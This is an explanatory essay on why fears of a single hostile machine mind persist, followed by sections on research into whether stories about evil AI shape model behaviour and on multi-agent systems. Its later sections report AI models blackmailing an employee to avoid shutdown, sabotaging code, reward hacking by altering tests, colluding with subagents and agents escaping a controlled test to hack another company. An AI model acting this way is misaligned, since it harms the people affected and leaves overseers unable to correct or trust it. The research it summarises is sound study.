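In 2026, rival AI companies run millions of separate agents, yet the picture of a single machine mind is as familiar as ever. Scholars have attributed its persistence to films, religion, the way people perceive groups, and the habit of reading human motives into machines. People may also keep returning to the fear because there is a real danger.

### What people fear about AI

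Surveys mostly ask about losing control of AI, which is only part of the picture of a single machine mind. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. Those who had heard of AI read eight predictions, four hopeful and four frightening. One, labelled "uprising", was that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us". Of the respondents, 44 percent had come across this idea before, 45 percent found it concerning and 7 percent found it exciting. Thirty percent thought it likely to come true, 16 percent thought it unlikely, and the rest were in between. More people, 51 percent, worried about becoming too reliant on machines that replace humans in jobs and relationships.

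The "uprising" prediction refers to computers in the plural, with no mention of an awakening or hatred. Someone who imagines thousands of competing programs could be just as worried by it as someone who imagines Skynet. The survey therefore shows that many people fear losing control, but not how many expect to lose it to a single machine mind.

More recent American polls have the same limitation. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults, which Futurism reported, 67 percent expected AI to have consequences beyond human control. A year later, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, The Express Tribune, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten consider it extremely or very important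 for the government to keep AI under human control.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose between dangers, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents. If films were the main source of the fear, one would expect autonomous agents to be the more common worry.

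### Stories that need a villain

Films might still determine what people imagine when they think about losing control. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, examined 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four pairs, each made up of a hope and the fear that comes with it:

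- People hope to live much longer and fear losing their identity.
- They hope for a life without work and fear becoming redundant.
- They hope that AI will satisfy their desires and fear that people will no longer need one another.
- They hope that AI will give them power over others and fear that it will turn against them.

Each hope turns into its fear when people lose control of the machine. A machine that a government builds to dominate its enemies could also dominate the government, which may be why Colossus and Skynet both begin as defence systems. But neither this hope nor this fear requires a single mind. The robots in *R.U.R.* have separate brains and still rebel, and a human army can also turn on its government.

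The needs of drama better explain why the single mind keeps returning. A film has about two hours to establish who wants what, and one villain with one goal takes much less time to introduce than a thousand companies with slightly different incentives. A single villain, such as the Borg queen, also gives the hero someone to argue with and one place where a handful of people can end the whole danger. In Paul Christiano's account, companies and governments slowly lose control, so a screenwriter would have nobody for the hero to confront and no final scene.

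Audiences also enjoy disaster. "Dystopia can be fun," the anthropologist Beth Singler says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*. She adds that most stories about AI are written for and by young white men, and she thinks this also influences AI researchers. In the same article, Dihal calls Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, meant to stop robots from harming people, a storytelling device. Asimov's plots usually depend on the laws conflicting or having unexpected results, because a robot that worked as intended would give him little to write about.

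All this explains why writers like the single machine mind, but there is much less evidence that their stories cause the public's fear. When Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, only 14 of the 622 who answered mentioned fiction. Two named *The Terminator*, and six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, about a robot boy who wants his mother's love. The researchers considered 14 mentions too few to support a conclusion.

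People can absorb an idea from films without naming the films. In the same survey, 156 people, a quarter of those who gave a description, mentioned robots, although most AI has no body. A more convincing test would randomly assign people to watch either *The Terminator* or an unrelated thriller, and measure their fears before the film, the next day and six months later. It would still miss the effect of growing up with such stories.

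### Groups that look like one mind

Another explanation starts with a trade-off in how people perceive groups. The more they see a group as having a mind, the less they tend to see minds in its members. Two psychologists demonstrated this in four small online experiments published in 2012. In the first, 24 people rated 20 groups, including the US Marine Corps, the New York Yankees and all Facebook users. They rated how much each group, and its average member, had a mind of its own, meaning the ability to plan, form intentions and think for itself. The two ratings had a correlation of −0.60, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Groups that seemed close-knit scored higher for group mind and lower for the minds of their members.

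In another experiment, 25 people watched two cartoons of fish. One showed fish of the same size swimming in a coordinated way, and the other showed fish of different sizes swimming without coordination. The participants rated how much mind they saw, from 1 to 7.

| | Mind of the group | Mind of the average fish |
|---|---|---|
| Same size, coordinated | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Different sizes, uncoordinated | 3.4 | 5.2 |

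An army of identical robots marching in step gives a viewer the same cues as the coordinated fish. The effect was weaker for groups of people. When 62 participants read about student clubs, they saw more mind in clubs whose members came from the same town and lived in the same house. But they rated the average member of such a club higher (5.4) than the club itself (4.5). So the cues can make a group seem more like one mind without making its members seem mindless. None of these experiments used machines or measured fear.

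Marlena Fraune and her colleagues tested reactions to robots and found that a group isn't automatically more frightening than a single robot. In *Three's company, or a crowd?* (Fraune, Kawakami and colleagues, 2015), robots entered university cafeterias in Japan and the United States, either alone or in groups. People rated a single social robot more positively than a group of social robots, but they rated functional robots more positively in groups. In *Rabble of Robots Effects* (Fraune, Sherrin and colleagues, 2015), which used videos of humanlike, animal-like and machinelike robots, people responded more warmly to groups than to single robots for some types and less warmly for others.

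A group's uniformity seems to matter more than its size. *Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes* (Fraune, Nishiwaki and colleagues, 2017) compared single robots, diverse groups and cohesive groups. In both countries studied, people found the cohesive groups more threatening than the diverse ones. This fits the idea that a crowd of identical machines is unsettling, but it doesn't show that people are unsettled because they see one mind behind the crowd. People saw more mind in diverse groups than in single robots, and were also more willing to interact with them.

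*You Had Me at Hello* (Bejarano, Reig and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing whether people picture a single machine mind. Its 166 participants imagined walking up to a help desk where three robots introduce themselves. Each person watched seven of 42 short animations, which varied who spoke, what the robots called themselves and whether they shared a name and a voice. In the 1,112 responses, participants described one mind behind all the robots 586 times and a separate mind in each robot 542 times, with some responses including both. One participant wrote, "Riley is the mind behind the three, interconnected units."

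Small changes in the introduction greatly affected how unified the robots seemed to participants. On ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100, robots with the same name and voice averaged 80, and those with their own names and voices averaged 54. Robots that spoke in unison averaged 84, compared with 62 when only one of the three spoke. However, the robots were simple drawings, and the researchers did not ask whether anyone was afraid of them.

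Bejarano and colleagues point out that the impression can be wrong in either direction. A single control program can run several robots that introduce themselves as separate individuals, and separate programs could share a name and a voice. Commercial chatbots give users many of the cues that suggest a single mind. Everyone who opens ChatGPT finds the same name and much the same manner, although each conversation has its own context. If the results for cartoon robots apply to chatbots, users will tend to imagine one ChatGPT that talks to everybody.

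### Human motives in machines

People also see intentions where there are none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people who chased, fought or hid from one another. The crowd in Forster's story makes a similar mistake when the beds stop arriving and it decides that somebody must be trying to become king. A person who sees a plan behind a stock market crash may be doing the same.

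This explains less about AI agents than it seems to. Nobody in 1944 believed that the triangles were really alive. Unlike the triangles, an AI agent carries out tasks, and it often writes down its next steps in plain language before taking them. Describing it as trying to finish a job can be the most accurate way to predict what it will do, but saying that it hates its operators is a much stronger claim.

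A related criticism is that people attribute their own drives to machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that stories of AI disaster project an aggressive male psychology onto intelligence, and that the ability to solve problems doesn't include a wish to dominate anyone. This is a good objection to AM, whose rage is entirely human, but a poor one to the argument about the AI that has to deliver maps by Friday, which resists being switched off only because it couldn't then deliver them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has answered the charge of projection in much the same way.

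Dihal interprets projection differently in a lecture for the University of Cambridge. She argues that people's hopes for AI require them to imagine machines with humanlike qualities, and that these qualities would also allow the machines to refuse. For example, a robot nurse that can refuse to give a patient a dangerous prescription needs enough judgement to overrule a doctor, and could then overrule one who is right. On this account, it is reasonable to fear disobedience, given what people want from AI.

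### Machines as gods

Scholars of religion see an old pattern in predictions about AI. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, calls it "Apocalyptic AI" and bases his case mainly on the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises the argument. Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings divide the world in two, describe the suffering of people stuck in the wrong part, and promise that these people will enter a glorious new world in transformed bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil similarly divide mind from body and software from hardware. They complain that biological brains learn slowly and die, and they promise a world of pure computation, which people will enter by uploading their minds into machines.

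The events also follow a similar order. Some Christians expect Jesus to rule on Earth for a thousand years before the Earth is destroyed and a New Jerusalem is created. In the AI version, technology first produces a paradise on Earth, and then machine life replaces biological life and spreads through the universe. Moravec calls this last stage a "Mind Fire", while Kurzweil describes it as the universe waking up.

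Geraci's comparison explains hopes better than fears. Moravec and Kurzweil look forward to the new world, and neither describes a tyrant with an army of robots. A resemblance also doesn't prove borrowing, since almost any prediction of enormous change will contain a bad present and a very different future. But Singler, whose essay Geraci and Robinson introduce, argues that anxiety is at the root of both the hope and the despair in apocalyptic visions of AI. This could help explain why the same imagined machine can be a saviour in some books and a destroyer in others.

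In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that technical people who reject traditional religion often recreate it in their ideas about AI, with an end of days and an entity that "runs the world". He thought this distracted people from more practical problems. For example, he imagined cheap, 3D-printed drones that kill people. He argued that the problem is the drones, whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI system sends them out, and that society has to find a way to stop them from spreading.

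Lanier's advice to concentrate on whatever does the physical damage remains useful, but who gives the orders matters more than he allowed. The police can arrest a group of teenagers, but an AI could run many copies of itself in different countries. Lanier also called an algorithm that could run such drones speculative, which made more sense in 2014 than it does now. An AI that can break into computers doesn't need drones to do harm.

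### One name for many things

Ordinary language may encourage people to imagine a single mind. News reports and conversations often say "the AI decided" even when the decision came from several programs and the people who set them up. *The paradox of group mind* suggests that small changes of wording matter for human groups, because "a group of people" may seem to have little mind while "people in a group" may seem to have more, perhaps as much as an individual. Researchers could test whether wording also matters for machines by describing an accident to some people as the work of "the AI" and to others as the work of "forty AI programs", with all other facts identical.

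Companies strengthen this impression by giving their products names and personalities, as Apple did with Siri. Lanier argued that this hides the people involved. His example was automatic translation, which seems to come from one machine but depended on the work of millions of human translators, which companies collected every day without paying for it. His main concern was the translators' lost income, but the example also shows how a single name can make the work of many people look like the work of one mind.

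Several governments have systems called Skynet. Britain used the name first, for a series of military communications satellites. The first went into orbit in 1969, fifteen years before *The Terminator*. The satellites only relay messages for the armed forces.

The US National Security Agency gave the name SKYNET to a program that analysed phone records from Pakistan. According to documents that The Intercept published in 2015, the program searched for patterns of calls and travel that might identify al-Qaeda couriers. One slide in the documents presented Ahmad Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's Islamabad office, as a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan denied it, and as a journalist he had good reason to travel to meet militants. The danger came from a program whose scores failed to distinguish reporting from terrorism, and from officials who might act on those scores.

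Skynet is also the usual English name for China's Tianwang, a network of police cameras. Chinese state television said in 2017 that the network had more than 20 million cameras. The Chinese name alludes to a line in the *Daodejing*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, which says that heaven's net has a wide mesh but lets nothing slip through. Chinese speakers may therefore associate the name with a proverb about justice rather than with the killer robots that English speakers think of.

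The three systems share the film's name, so headline writers find the comparison very hard to resist. But the systems have no connection with one another, and the British satellites and the Chinese cameras did not take their names from the film. The shared name can keep the picture familiar even when a system meets hardly any of the six claims.

### Fear that follows arguments and events

The fear may also return simply because people hear good arguments for it and keep seeing real events that support them. Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning about shutdown does not depend on any film. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company. Executives and researchers have also publicly warned about the dangers of their own technology.

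Worry has grown as AI has become more capable. Knight (2026), in *Pew survey*, reports that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Lack of familiarity doesn't seem to be the reason. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), half of all Americans said they were worried about AI, as did 48 percent of daily users. But films about dangerous AI also came out in those years, including the horror film *M3GAN* (2022), about a murderous robot doll, and the last two *Mission: Impossible* films, in which the villain is a rogue AI. We therefore can't tell from the rise alone whether people were responding to events or to stories.

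The polls around the July incident are not decisive either. In September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent a month earlier, according to *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them was

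√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points,

so the increase may have been chance. Over a longer period, Quinnipiac University Poll found little change between March and September in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, although the incident took place in between. But a person could reasonably become more afraid of autonomous agents without expecting more trouble at work or at home.

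The fear is hard to explain by events alone. British newspapers of the 1940s and early 1950s worried about humans going extinct as "victims of their own brain products" (Oxford University Press, 2018). When the public first saw a pilot version of a computer that Alan Turing had designed, the press found it almost as frightening as the atom bomb, though it could do little besides arithmetic. The newspapers were reacting to what such machines might become, and Turing took that possibility seriously too. In a 1951 talk, he said that once machines could think, people should expect them to take control at some stage. Arguments and stories are hard to separate here, because Turing illustrated his argument by referring his listeners to *Erewhon*, a Victorian novel by Samuel Butler.

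The way experts argue somewhat supports the view that the fear rests on reasons. Koçak and colleagues found 209 conclusions about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, in their collection of podcast interviews. Of these, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The two sides disagreed mainly about what causes what and what will happen next, questions that evidence can in principle settle. Across all topics, pessimists also gave slightly longer arguments, averaging 5.85 premises to the optimists' 5.47. But a long argument can still be wrong, and Koçak and colleagues note that the reasons people give in public may differ from the ones that persuaded them. Podcast guests are also much more used to defending their opinions than most people are.

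### Evidence that could separate the explanations

If people's fear tracks the danger, it should rise after a serious incident and fall after, say, a reliable method for detecting disobedient agents becomes available. Researchers could test this by questioning the same people every month. If stories are responsible, worry should follow film releases instead. What people fear should also change to fit the evidence. The July incident gives them reason to worry more about agents that exchange messages, but no new reason to expect an AI that hates people. If reading about the incident made people more convinced that a machine had awakened, that would favour the psychological explanations.

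Experiments could separate the causes more cleanly. Participants could read about a group of delivery robots that occasionally ignore instructions. Some would read that the robots look alike and speak in unison, and others that the robots have different shapes and voices, but both versions would include the same number of ignored instructions. A difference in fear between the two sets of readers would come from how the robots look and sound. The researchers could then halve the number of ignored instructions for some readers and see whether their fear declines. People may respond to actual danger and still exaggerate it when the robots look alike.

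The explanations probably account for different parts of the picture. The arguments and events give people reasons to worry about losing control of AI, and about many agents working together in ways nobody wanted. They give much less reason to expect a sudden awakening, hatred of humanity or a villain that can be attacked in one place. The needs of drama and the way people perceive groups explain those additions fairly well, which is why the worry keeps returning in the form of Skynet.

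### Why the origin of a fear does not settle whether it is justified

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of inferring that a belief is false because it has a bad origin. Someone may be afraid of flying because of a film about a plane crash, but the safety of their next flight still depends on the aircraft, the crew and the weather. Similarly, proof that everyone who fears AI got the idea from *The Terminator* would not weaken the argument about shutdown.

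The origin does affect how much the fear itself counts as evidence. A standard rule of probability expresses this:

odds of danger after learning of the fear = odds before × P(fear | danger) ÷ P(fear | no danger)

People's fear is evidence of a real danger only if they are more likely to be afraid when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose someone puts the chance of a real danger at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If people are equally likely to be afraid either way, because films frighten them regardless, the chance stays at 10 percent. If they are twice as likely to be afraid when the danger is real, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18 percent.

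So even a complete psychological explanation of the fear would only stop people from citing its popularity as evidence, and would not lower the chance below 10 percent. Confidence that AI is safe may likewise come from wishful thinking, a friendly chatbot or shares in an AI company, and may still be correct.

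## What stories of hostile AI do to public debate and to the models

The picture of a single machine mind can do harm even if it is wrong. Some critics say that talk of machine takeover draws attention away from the damage AI already does. Some AI researchers worry that language models learn to act like the hostile machines in stories. Experiments have tested the first claim on people and the second on models.

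### Whether talk of doom crowds out present harms

*Big bang, low bar* (2024) recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) made a similar complaint about science fiction. One said that vivid stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

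The charge makes most sense when something is scarce. If a parliament has time to pass only one AI law this year and chooses one on superintelligence, people who were denied loans by a biased program will have to wait.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) assesses the claims that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, and leads politicians to write laws for machines that don't exist yet. The philosophers found little evidence for these causal links. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. Risto Uuk is not a neutral party, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

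The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants saw five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style.

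The doom headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. Participants in the third experiment thought these present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

The exception was the second experiment, in which people who saw the doom headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of tests, this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, people who saw the headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. If doom headlines do distract people from present harms, the effect is too small or too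 inconsistent to show up reliably.

But people using a rating scale can report more worry about every risk at once, while a parliament has limited time for debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly concludes that the Zurich experiments count against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but leave open the effects on funding, regulators' attention and the political agenda. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with a lifetime of films.

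### Warnings that sound like films

People who take the danger seriously have the opposite complaint, that its resemblance to films makes it easy to dismiss. For example, when Hoes announced the study on social media, she wrote that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed her finding, called this wording "totally inappropriate". The phrase refers to a risk that leading AI scientists and chief executives ranked alongside pandemics and nuclear war in a 2023 public statement.

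The example shows that even a careful researcher uses the label, but not that the label changes anyone's mind. Researchers could test that by printing the same warning beside a picture of either the Terminator or a data centre and asking readers how credible it is. Warnings about extinction may also fail to persuade people for reasons unrelated to films. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that jobs, relationships and mental health are better subjects for raising concern. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they tested whether the messages persuaded people, not whether they distracted them.

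### How a model could learn the villain's part

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew attention to the possible effect on the models in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). "Misalignment" means that an AI acts against what its developers intended. The hypothesis has three steps:

1. The text used for training contains many descriptions of how AIs behave, from film plots to research papers about deceptive machines.
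2. In learning to predict this text, a model learns that a character described as an AI often lies to its operators or resists being switched off.
3. Developers then tell the model that it is an AI assistant. It continues the text as such a character would, and may therefore lie or resist as well.

None of this requires the model to become self-aware or feel anything about people. If the model runs as an agent, the next line it writes in the story may be a command that a computer carries out.

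Readers of Turner's essay raised two good objections. One was that a model would understand self-preservation even without HAL 9000, since the idea also appears outside fiction about AI. The other was that a much more capable AI would work out the advantages of deception for itself, as Omohundro's argument about the chess-playing robot suggests. Turner answered that he was concerned that text describing AI as deceptive makes a model more likely to deceive, not that it teaches the model about deception. That seems right for present models, but it doesn't answer the objection about far more capable ones.

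Another reader feared that people would use the hypothesis to blame those who warn about AI for causing the danger. Turner added a notice to the essay asking developers to change how they train AI, rather than asking pessimists to keep quiet. He thought self-censorship would make no difference among trillions of words. He later told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical".

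### Models trained on different accounts of AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. One version got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds such as HAL, a little over 9 percent of the main collection. Two more versions got the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of new, machine-written documents about AIs in risky situations, with the AIs behaving badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. The new documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries.

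The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Some questions came from articles and others from a textbook. The added documents dealt with situations similar to those in the article questions, but none matched the textbook questions. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

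| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

What the models learned about AIs in general clearly affected their answers about what they would do themselves. But good examples helped much more than bad ones hurt, and the bad ones made no difference on the textbook questions. Even the worst model's result was 50 percent, which random choice would also produce, so it doesn't show a consistent preference for bad behavior.

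The filter removed news reports and safety research as well as stories about hostile AI, so nobody can tell how much of the drop from 45 to 31 percent was due to the stories. Fiction also worked poorly as a remedy. Tice and colleagues added thousands of public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and these helped far less than the documents about specific risky decisions. Most of the text in a novel is about scenery and other characters, and those documents were also much closer to the test questions.

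Part of the effect survived later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still gave misaligned answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct, which is roughly the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

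### What happened in larger models

In March 2026 researchers at OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes how they gave one copy of the model 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another copy the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third copy none. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

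The copies differed in the expected order on Tice's multiple-choice questions, though by less than in the original experiment. The difference mostly disappeared in realistic conversations. The three copies were indistinguishable on average in tests where the model acted as an agent, such as programming problems it could pass only by cheating. On one conversation test, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples. The researchers suspect that reading about misalignment of either kind may make the subject more prominent for the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

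Anthropic has put more of the blame on fiction. In a 2025 test, its Claude models handled a company's email and learned that an employee who was having an affair was about to shut them down. They often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic later wrote on X that the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Euronews (2026).

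The company's research paper, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), gives a more complicated account. It concludes that the main problem was a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered agents that use tools. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar situation the model treated its instructions as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs, most likely from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that a Claude model sabotaged work more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, apparently because it had learned to be good as Claude more than as an AI in general.

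Kutasov and colleagues also had a model write stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on these stories and on documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model had not just memorised the right answer. This is better evidence for good stories than Tice and colleagues found, but it doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, and Kutasov and colleagues report no experiment in which they removed hostile stories from the training data. They also reduced misconduct without fiction, from 22 percent to about 1 percent on three similar tests, by training on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas.

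### Which characters a model copies

Stories with no AI in them can affect a model too. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short, machine-written stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After training, the model gave such advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and never with polite ones. In one case, it gave sound advice about a kitchen circuit breaker but, after an insult, recommended bypassing the breaker.

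The model copied some characters more than others. When helpful characters had an odd habit of talking about bees and dismissive ones talked about crows, it mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. It also learned more from characters at universities like Yale and Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious ones. If models also copy helpful fictional machines more, HAL, who is polite and useful for much of *2001*, may be a more dangerous influence than Skynet, though nobody has tested this.

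Stories written by people may have less effect than these experiments suggest. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that make four models misbehave. When they strengthened one such pattern in a Google model, 62 percent of its answers were misaligned. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated these patterns and found many pages about villains and domination, including fan pages about fictional characters.

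This fits the hypothesis well. But when the researchers trained the models further on those human-written pages, the models mostly became incoherent rather than misaligned. Machine-written questions and answers based on the same pages did produce misaligned answers, up to about 10 percent of the time, so the format or style of the text evidently matters as well as the subject. The experiment doesn't fully rule out fiction as a cause, because further training of a finished model differs from including the same pages among billions of others in its initial training.

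### Rewards for cheating

Answering a quiz differs from acting in a real company's network, where training on tasks may affect a model's conduct more than stories do. Developers now train agents heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. This can encourage reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, an agent that earns full marks by altering the test of its own program learns that cheating works, even without stories about hostile AI.

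Geodesic Research (2026), the organisation behind Tice's experiments, now considers long training of this kind a likely cause of misalignment in the most advanced models. It still hopes that better early training will help models resist. The misconduct reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) is also unlike most film villains' behaviour. The cases include models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data.

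But stories and rewards may work together. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that models which learned reward hacking also became misaligned in other ways. Ordinary safety training fixed their behaviour in conversations but not in agent tasks. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad. The models learned to cheat from the rewards, but what they had learned from text about cheaters seems to have determined what else they did.

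### No test of stories about collective minds

No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of stories about collective minds in particular. The documents from Tice and colleagues mostly describe one AI making one decision, and their questions concern what a single AI would do. The closest test, which OpenAI included among its agent tests, measured collusion between an agent and its subagents. The copy trained on text about well-behaved AIs did best on it but worst on a test of checking long documents, so the collusion result may be due to chance.

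A proper test would train one model on stories like the Borg's, in which many bodies share one will, and another on stories in which similar machines argue, refuse orders and report one another. Researchers would then give several instances of each model a shared task and a chance to help one another cheat. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 called themselves a "swarm", but without such a test this proves little, since they could have picked up the word from a novel, a robotics paper or a software manual.

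## Many copies of one model: what AI instances share and what they do not

Every instance of a language model has learned the same things, whether from stories, rewards or anything else. A developer can start a thousand instances that differ only in the text they are working from, whereas even identical twins grow up with different brains. Software can also copy that text halfway through a job, so that two instances continue from the same past. In these ways, the instances of one model are closer to a single mind than any army or company is.

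Developers started connecting instances in 2023. That spring, many programmers tried AutoGPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop and could start more instances to handle parts of a job, though it often got stuck repeating itself. Researchers at Stanford University and Google ran 25 characters in a simulated town on the same OpenAI model and gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The others couldn't access her memory and heard about the party only when somebody told them. She invited 12 of them, and 5 came.

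### How an orchestrator and its subagents answer a question

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a commercial system that many people have used. Suppose a user asks who sits on the boards of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The system works in six steps:

1. The orchestrator plans how to answer the question and saves the plan outside its context. It needs the saved copy because the software cuts off whatever exceeds 200,000 tokens.
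2. It writes a brief for each subagent, an agent that does one part of the job. The brief gives the aim, the form of the answer, advice on tools and the limits of the task.
3. Typically three to five subagents search at the same time. Each has its own context, judges what it finds and chooses its next search.
4. Each subagent sends its findings back as text. The orchestrator receives a condensed version of what the subagent read.
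5. The orchestrator combines the findings and, if something is missing, starts more subagents.
6. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources, and the user gets the result.

The quality of the briefs matters a great deal. When the orchestrator wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Even in the finished system, the orchestrator had only a weak form of central command. It sent each subagent one order, received one report back, and had to wait for a whole group to finish before it could continue. It couldn't correct a subagent that was going wrong, and the subagents couldn't consult one another.

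In Anthropic's own test, a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone. The team found the board members, but the single agent, which searched for one thing at a time, did not. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and found that the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from reading more, which separate contexts make possible, rather than from collective intelligence.

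### Teams of a thousand in 2026

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing. In October 2026, Anthropic began letting its customers run up to 1,000 agents at once. A Chinese news report, *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* (杨, 2026), says the company hid 70 bugs in a 116,000-line program. A single agent found between 14 and 27 of them, depending on the run, while a team of agents consistently found 66.

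A month later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. They all ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and each had its own virtual machine with no internet access.

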